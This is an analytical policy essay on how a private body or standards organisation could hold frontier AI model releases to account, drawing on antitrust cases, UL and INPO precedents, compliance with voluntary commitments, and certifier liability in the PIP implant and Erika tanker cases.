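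California law offers another way to make a promise enforceable. SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer could commit in its framework not to release a model that a named body has refused. However, the penalty is small compared with the cost of a delay, and the developer could amend the framework before its next launch.

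A developer would also be foolish to accept such a contract if its competitors didn't, because it would lose customers to them with every refusal. Developers could solve this by all signing together, but that creates a problem under antitrust law.

### Rivals who agree to hold back products

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company injured by such an agreement can claim three times its losses. Anthropic could lawfully decide on its own to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. But if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had agreed not to sell any model that strong, customers could have complained that three competitors had conspired to keep such models from them.

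A safety motive would not by itself make an agreement between developers to slow down legal under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise for a particular industry. Developers who defended their agreement by saying that racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

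Courts are more tolerant of safety standards, which help buyers and can make markets work better. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. But a standards body can still be liable if its members use it against a rival, as happened to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

ASME wrote a widely used safety code for boilers. In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, was selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the ASME committee responsible for that part of the code. He and the chairman helped draft a question to their own committee, and the chairman's answer suggested that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then showed the answer to customers. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME itself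 liable, although it had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments turn into law. A proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in more buildings threatened makers of steel pipe. Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its 1980 meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law protects, but the Supreme Court refused to treat a private association as a legislature.

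An OpenAI engineer on an AI body's technical committee might judge a jailbreak of a rival's model serious after excusing a similar one in an OpenAI model. Even if the engineer was sincere, the rival would have some grounds to sue. The body could lower this risk by keeping developers' employees out of decisions about particular models, publishing its criteria in advance and giving companies a proper appeal.

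Having cloud providers enforce the refusal would be riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without one. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. If Google helped run a standards body and its cloud business then refused to host a rival's model because the body had not approved it, the rival could make a similar complaint.

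A 2004 federal law can spare a standards organization triple damages if it notifies the government and follows open, balanced procedures. The law doesn't give participating companies the same protection, so the developers behind the Standards Authority could still face them.

Thomas wants Congress to include an antitrust exception for safety coordination in the law creating an SRO. As a stopgap, he proposes an agreement under the Defense Production Act, like the one the Trump administration sponsored for medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020. The act gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, but the attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. A common testing protocol would meet this standard more easily than a joint pause on releases.

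### How Underwriters Laboratories got its power

Private bodies have sometimes gained authority without a law establishing them. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) opened in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers. Electric lighting was new, and insurers were paying for fires caused by badly made wiring. UL tested electrical products and published lists of those that passed. Manufacturers paid for the tests and accepted later inspections of their factories.

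UL couldn't ban a product, but selling one without its approval became difficult. Insurers could charge more for a building with unapproved equipment or refuse to cover it. Large retailers wanted the UL mark to protect themselves from lawsuits and angry customers. Cities and states adopted electrical codes, and their inspectors looked for equipment that a recognized laboratory had tested. Federal workplace rules also require such testing for much electrical equipment, but employers can now use products approved by UL's competitors.

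A private body's safety test can quickly become hard to ignore when retailers and a government agency back it. After hoverboards with lithium batteries began catching fire in 2015, retailers including Amazon stopped selling many of them. UL had a standard for their electrical systems by early 2016, and in February the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned companies that it would treat boards that did not meet the standard as hazardous. That July, companies recalled about half a million boards.

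Each of these pressures is weaker for AI. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them, but no insurer has a record of catastrophes caused by frontier models. Insurers have also been trying to avoid the risk, and standard policy wording that lets American insurers exclude harm from generative AI came into use in January 2026. Insurers that exclude this harm have no reason to demand that models be tested for it.

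Cloud marketplaces and app stores could play the role of retailers by refusing to carry models without a certificate. But Google and Microsoft run large cloud businesses and also build or invest in frontier models, whereas department stores seldom made the appliances they sold. AI also has no equivalent of the local inspector, because a model reaches customers without anyone visiting their buildings.

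### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a closer parallel to a frontier AI body because its members fear rare disasters. US power companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. INPO teams, which include engineers from other companies, regularly spend about two weeks at a plant examining how people work, then score the plant from 1 to 5.

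INPO does not publish the scores, but its members' chief executives hear how their plants compare with others. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how much a bad rating could embarrass an executive in front of peers. The industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them, can also see INPO's findings.

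Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticized its management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, that the company's culture was to blame, and the company's top two executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism influenced who ran the company, but only after a regulator had closed the plant. Rees called the NRC the "gorilla in the closet", a threat that made companies take their private inspectors seriously.

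AI developers share one of the nuclear industry's reasons to cooperate, since a disaster caused by one company could bring harsh rules for all of them. But power companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies. A utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers by teaching one in California how to run a reactor safely, and regulators often let utilities pass the cost of improvements on to their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and engineers, so each has more to lose by showing its problems to the other's staff.

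AI also lacks an insurer like the nuclear industry's. Developers could set up their own, but with only five or six members, one large claim might bankrupt the insurer. The most important difference is that no US agency licenses frontier models. The Commerce Department did stop Fable 5, but that decision had no connection to a private inspector's rating. Developers would have a stronger reason to comply with a standards body's refusal if the body could refer those who ignored it to an official with clear power to act.

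### Whether companies keep their promises

Some of the companies that would join a voluntary body have already made promises to the government. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted eight commitments at the White House. They agreed, for example, to protect model weights from theft, report publicly on safety and let outsiders test their models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple did in July 2024.

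*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13% and the average company 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, which does not mean that the company had broken its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and only one commitment required public reporting. Apple had joined just five months before the cut-off. The study is two years out of date as a measure of behavior, but it is still useful as a warning about design, because the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so even a company that kept every one could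 not easily prove it.

Later evidence is also mixed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 published frameworks by the end of 2025. xAI published only a draft by the February deadline, missed its own May date for a final version and released one in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card describing the safety tests. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments.

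These companies mostly kept their promises, but sometimes late. Publishing a document late deprives the public of some information, but a company that obeyed a refusal three weeks late would already have released its model. The White House accord's end-of-December deadline for hiring auditors will be a newer test, but even full compliance would show only that the signatories can keep a fairly easy promise.

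### Developers and models that are hardest to reach

A statute could require every American developer above a threshold to take part. Without one, a company could stay out, and some companies would be easier to pressure than others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so cloud providers could in theory refuse to run a model that had failed its tests. Google, Meta and SpaceX have large data centers of their own, so cloud providers have the least power over these companies, including Meta, whose chief executive opposed the Standards Authority.

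Government purchasing can influence a company with its own data centers, but only if the company wants government business. The president could require a pass for federal contracts without waiting for Congress, as Thomas proposes. This would matter to companies competing for defense work, but it would not necessarily stop them from releasing a model to other customers. Anthropic kept launching models after the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk in February 2026.

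Thomas's ban on uncertified models could control business use of closed foreign models, because it would apply to the companies that host them, resell access or build products on them. The ban would work without the foreign developer's cooperation, but the developer would have to supply the model for testing if it wanted the ban lifted. The developer's staff could not take part in the most sensitive cyber and biological tests, because foreign nationals can't get US security clearances.

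In 2024, Congress acted against TikTok through intermediaries, prohibiting app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it. A similar law could require Apple and Google to remove a foreign AI app that an SRO had refused, but only if the president wanted the law enforced. People could still reach the developer's website through software that hides their location.

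Open-weight models have to be stopped before publication. An American developer can be fined or ordered not to publish, though it might argue that the First Amendment protects the weights as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment covers encryption source code. Model weights are lists of numbers that people can't read the way they read source code, so the case may not settle how courts would treat them.

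Once a developer abroad has published a model, American law can restrict only its use, for example through Thomas's registry of approved open-weight models. Cloud providers could check the registry before hosting a model, and agencies could require contractors to use listed versions. These rules would keep a refused model out of most hospitals and banks, but they would do little to stop criminals, possibly the testers' main concern, from running it on private hardware.

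If a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers or app stores to reject it. A cloud provider might notice unusually heavy use of its chips, but it would rarely know which model was running or what the model was doing. The provider could cut the developer off, though this would also shut down products that had passed their tests. The government could require its contractors to submit internal models too, as Thomas's SRO would require of its members. If a company ran a refused model in its own data centers, perhaps only employees and embedded evaluators could report it.

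## Who answers for a wrong decision

Even a body that can enforce its refusals may approve a model that later causes serious harm, or block one that would have been safe and useful. Reviewers rarely get equal blame for these two mistakes, and the blame they expect can influence their decisions.

### Unequal blame

Critics of drug regulation have complained for decades that regulators face more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. People harmed by a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved can find out what harmed them and hire lawyers, but patients who die while the agency delays a good drug usually never learn that it would have saved them. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of the first genetically engineered human insulin, recalled that his team was ready to approve it after four months in 1982, when reviews averaged two and a half years.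 His supervisor refused to sign, worried about how such a quick approval would look if something went wrong.

Suppose that approving a harmful model costs the public $10 billion on average, and blocking a safe one costs $200 million. The public does best if the body blocks any model with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful. Reviewers who expect full blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the blame for a needless delay will start blocking at about 0.2%. They will block every model with a risk between about 0.2% and 2%, even though the public would be better off having it.

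Dependence on fees has the opposite effect. An evaluator that refuses a model may lose the client immediately, while a disaster from approving one may never happen, or may happen after the evaluator has closed. If the evaluator bears all the harm from a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a disaster, it will approve models with up to about a 17% risk of disaster.

AI reviewers may get more blame for caution than drug reviewers do. When they block a model, its developer is a rich company that can complain loudly, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. If they approve a model that is later used in a cyberattack, its part in the attack may be hard to prove, especially if the attacker used several models. A private body could therefore become too lenient, then far too strict after its first disaster.

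### What each means of accountability costs

Most ways of holding a body to account catch one kind of mistake better than the other.

| Means | Mistakes it is likely to catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Both, if readers can see enough to judge | Some risk of exposing secrets |
| Appeal | Mostly wrong refusals, because developers don't appeal against a pass | Time at the frontier |
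| Removal of members | Whichever mistakes annoy the person who can dismiss them | Independence |
| Loss of license | Mostly wrong approvals, after a disaster or a failed repeat test | One of the few qualified evaluators |
| Liability | Mostly wrong approvals, because injured people sue | Evaluators may refuse the work or demand needless safeguards |
| Outside review | Both, if the reviewer also studies refusals | Money and more scarce experts |

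The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let developers challenge orders against them but would give nobody a matching right to challenge a decision to leave a dangerous model on the market. A developer under an emergency order could ask the commerce secretary to lift it and get an answer within 14 days. It could also challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A release body could let hospitals or independent evaluators ask for a review when a model is approved, but it would have to stop developers from using the same right to delay their competitors.

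Outside review could be more balanced. The National Transportation Safety Board is a better model than the Government Accountability Office's yearly report on IVOs, which would not have to cover whether particular verdicts were right. The board investigates plane crashes to find their causes, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for people to be frank. It can also criticize the agency that certified the aircraft, as it did after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

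Similar investigators could review a release body's refusals by checking whether the harm it feared had happened once rival models of about the same ability had been on sale for six months. Drug regulators get this kind of evidence when another country approves a drug first. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the FDA delayed approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She became a national hero when the drug was found to cause severe birth defects.

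### Independence and the power to punish

Anyone who can dismiss or sue a decision-maker can also influence its decisions. A president who can fire reviewers for approving a dangerous model can also fire them for rejecting a model made by a friend. Letting developers sue over careless refusals would protect them from real mistakes, but a small nonprofit reviewer might then approve a doubtful model to avoid a lawsuit from a rich company.

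American judges are a useful comparison. Nobody can sue them for damages over a ruling, even a terrible one, and federal judges lose their jobs only through impeachment. They are still accountable, because they usually hear both sides in public and explain important decisions, and a higher court can reverse them. A judge stays in office after a reversal, so the higher court can correct the decision without gaining power over the judge's career.

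A release body could follow the same principle. Its members would serve fixed terms and could lose their posts for taking a bribe or hiding a shareholding, but not for an unpopular verdict, which someone else could still reverse. Under American law, members' jobs could not be fully protected from disputes over their verdicts, because courts expect officials to control a private body that uses government power. But Congress could make that control harder to abuse, for example by requiring a published finding of misconduct before any dismissal.

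### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

European courts have had to decide what a private certifier owes to strangers harmed by a product it approved. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a "notified body", a private certifier authorized by a government, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland.

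TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004, according to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court. But PIP had secretly been using an unapproved industrial gel since October 2002. French government inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the company went into liquidation two weeks later. The implants were at risk of rupturing early, and the French health ministry advised women to have them removed.

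According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. The French courts, however, found that TÜV's auditors had looked at purchase orders. This made TÜV's position worse, because since 2002 PIP had bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making, and in 2004 it bought none. The auditors also repeatedly found serious problems with sterilization and the handling of complaints, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate.

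The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But it must stay alert, and if evidence suggests that a device breaks the rules, it must take all the steps needed to decide whether the certificate should stand. The court left each country to decide when a notified body that fails in this duty must compensate patients.

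French courts took ten years to settle TÜV's liability. A Toulon court held it liable in 2013, and TÜV paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 women before an appeal court cleared it, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015) reported. The appeal ruling would have made the women repay the money, but the Cour de cassation overturned it in 2018, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018). In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV responsible. A Paris court did the same in May, though TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the Paris ruling contradicted a January ruling in Versailles.

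The Cour de cassation upheld TÜV's liability in May 2023. It accepted that by September 2006 the warning signs justified a surprise visit, which would have uncovered the drums of industrial gel. It also faulted the Paris court for not dating the liability from earlier, since the gel purchases had already looked suspicious. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation noted a lower court's finding that auditors should have spotted the discrepancy in November 2004.

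The ruling also described a relationship that had become too close. Auditors from TÜV's French sister company took part in nearly all the inspections. That company had done business with PIP since 1997 and had come to manage PIP's commercial relations with the certifier, including setting the certifier's fee.

PIP was bankrupt, so the certifier was the obvious company to sue. In a separate case, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women, about €60 million in total, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported before the EU ruling that German courts had rejected every claim against TÜV that they had decided. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim too, although in 2020 it sent another patient's case back for reconsideration.

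The scandal changed how certifiers work. In 2013 the European Commission issued guidelines on unannounced audits, but these created no new legal duties. A 2017 regulation made such audits compulsory at least once every five years. It also set stricter conditions for certifiers, and there were too few certifiers to reassess every device on time. In 2023, partly to prevent shortages, the EU gave manufacturers of existing devices until as late as the end of 2028 to meet the new rules. Suddenly tightening the rules for AI evaluators could cause similar delays.

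### RINA and the *Erika*

Classification societies are private organizations that inspect ships and certify their condition, normally for a fee from the owner. In 1998 the Italian society RINA took on the *Erika*, a 23-year-old tanker registered in Malta. It surveyed the hull that year, when a shipyard replaced some corroded steel. In November 1999 a RINA surveyor noticed more corrosion but let the ship keep sailing, with a closer inspection due in January. On December 12 the *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

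In 2008, a Paris criminal court convicted RINA of pollution, along with the oil company Total and the ship's owner and manager. The court found that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate hastily and under commercial pressure. It fined RINA €375,000 and held the four jointly liable for about €192 million in damages, which an appeal court raised to about €200 million.

RINA argued that it shared Malta's state immunity because it had also issued certificates on Malta's behalf. The appeal court held that RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the case without claiming it in time. In 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction. It also found that RINA had been reckless, so a treaty directing most oil-spill claims to the shipowner could not protect it.

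The EU tightened its rules for classification societies in 2001 and soon afterward created a maritime safety agency, whose staff inspect the societies. A 2009 law added fines and required the societies to set up an independent organization to check their quality systems.

The courts held both certifiers liable for doing too little about warning signs they already had, not just for approving a product that turned out to be dangerous. Under that approach, an AI evaluator would have a good defense if it tested a model carefully and missed a new kind of attack, but not if it saw the model write working attack code and described it as a minor issue. But the final French judgments came about 13 years after each scandal broke, which is longer than many AI evaluators have existed.

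### Immunity for IVOs

Both certifiers would probably have escaped liability under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives. The bill would make an IVO "immune from suit and liability" for any loss that results when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed materializes. The only condition is that the IVO was licensed at the time of the assessment.

The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill borrows its definition from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects makers and providers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. As the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022) explains, a victim has to show three things:

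- The defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose.
- The defendant knew there was no legal or factual justification.
- The defendant disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit.

The victim would have to prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, which means showing that the claim is highly probable. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than false. The victim also could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the government's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

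TÜV's auditors were careless and RINA was reckless, but no court found that either wanted to achieve a wrongful purpose. The exception also does not cover property damage. If an IVO knowingly lied about a model that then caused a $5 billion cyberattack without injuring anyone, the victims could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids such lies but sets fines only for developers, so the IVO's main penalty would be losing its license. General laws against deceiving the government might also apply.

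The immunity is also one-sided because it covers only claims that arise from a catastrophe. A developer could still sue an IVO over an unfairly harsh report, unless their contract prevented it. An IVO that feared lawsuits would therefore have more reason to be lenient than strict.

Supporters can argue that nobody would take the work without protection. A single claim over a disaster on the scale the bill covers could bankrupt any likely IVO, and insurers are wary of AI risks. An IVO that could be ruined by an honest mistake might also recommend every safeguard it could think of. Victims could still sue the developer, which would have much more money and made the choice to release the model.

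Congress used similar reasoning in the PREP Act, because it wanted companies to produce medical treatments quickly in an emergency. But the PREP Act protects companies only under a government declaration that covers a particular threat for a limited time. People seriously injured by a covered product can apply to a government compensation program without proving fault. The FRONTIER Act's immunity has no end date, and the bill creates no fund for victims.

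Virginia gives milder protection to the independent reviewers who settle disputes over health insurance claims. They are immune unless they act in bad faith or with gross negligence, under the Code of Virginia's *Independent review organizations to be held harmless*. A similar rule would protect an IVO that made an honest mistake but not one that ignored clear evidence. Congress could also cap damages and require insurance, as EU law did for notified bodies like TÜV. A cap of $60 million would cover little of the victims' losses from a $5 billion attack, but it would give an IVO that earned $20 million a year from a client a strong reason to follow up warning signs. A public fund could cover more of the losses.

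Judges also have broad immunity, but they publish their reasons, and higher courts can reverse their decisions. The case for protecting IVOs would be stronger if the public could see how they reached their conclusions.

### Publishing reasons without publishing secrets

A release body could explain most decisions without revealing anything dangerous. A published decision on Fable 5, for example, could have described what kind of attack code the model wrote, how many attempts it took, how weaker models handled the same requests and what Anthropic had to fix. It could have left out the prompts that got around the safeguards. The body could also protect trade secrets by giving a range for a model's training compute instead of the exact figure.

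Under the FRONTIER Act, the public version of an IVO's report could leave out trade secrets, details of cybersecurity and safeguards, private information about individuals, and anything that would endanger the public or national security. The cuts would have to be limited to what is reasonably necessary, and the report would have to describe and justify them. But the developer would publish the report, and the bill gives the IVO no express right to publish its own version or to object to the cuts.

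Three kinds of officials could challenge a cut to a report as too broad: the under secretary who licenses IVOs, the US attorney general, and the attorneys general of states that have signed up to receive the reports. The under secretary would then have 30 days to rule and could read the full text. Journalists, researchers and victims could not request this review. They could not get the report through a freedom of information request either, because the bill exempts it.

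The under secretary is an awkward choice of referee because if the hidden passages showed that an IVO had done poor work, they would also embarrass the office that licensed it. For final emergency orders, the commerce secretary would both make the decision and choose what to remove from the published version, although Congress would get its own copy of each order.

Disputed redactions could go to a separate panel, perhaps made up of a retired judge and two engineers with security clearances and no ties to developers. IVOs and members of the public could bring complaints to it. The US government already has an interagency panel that hears appeals when an agency refuses to declassify a document, and in most cases that panel has released at least part of the material.

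Some redactions could also expire. Google's security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and a release body could disclose a jailbreak once the developer had blocked it. Instructions for making a dangerous virus would have to stay secret for much longer.
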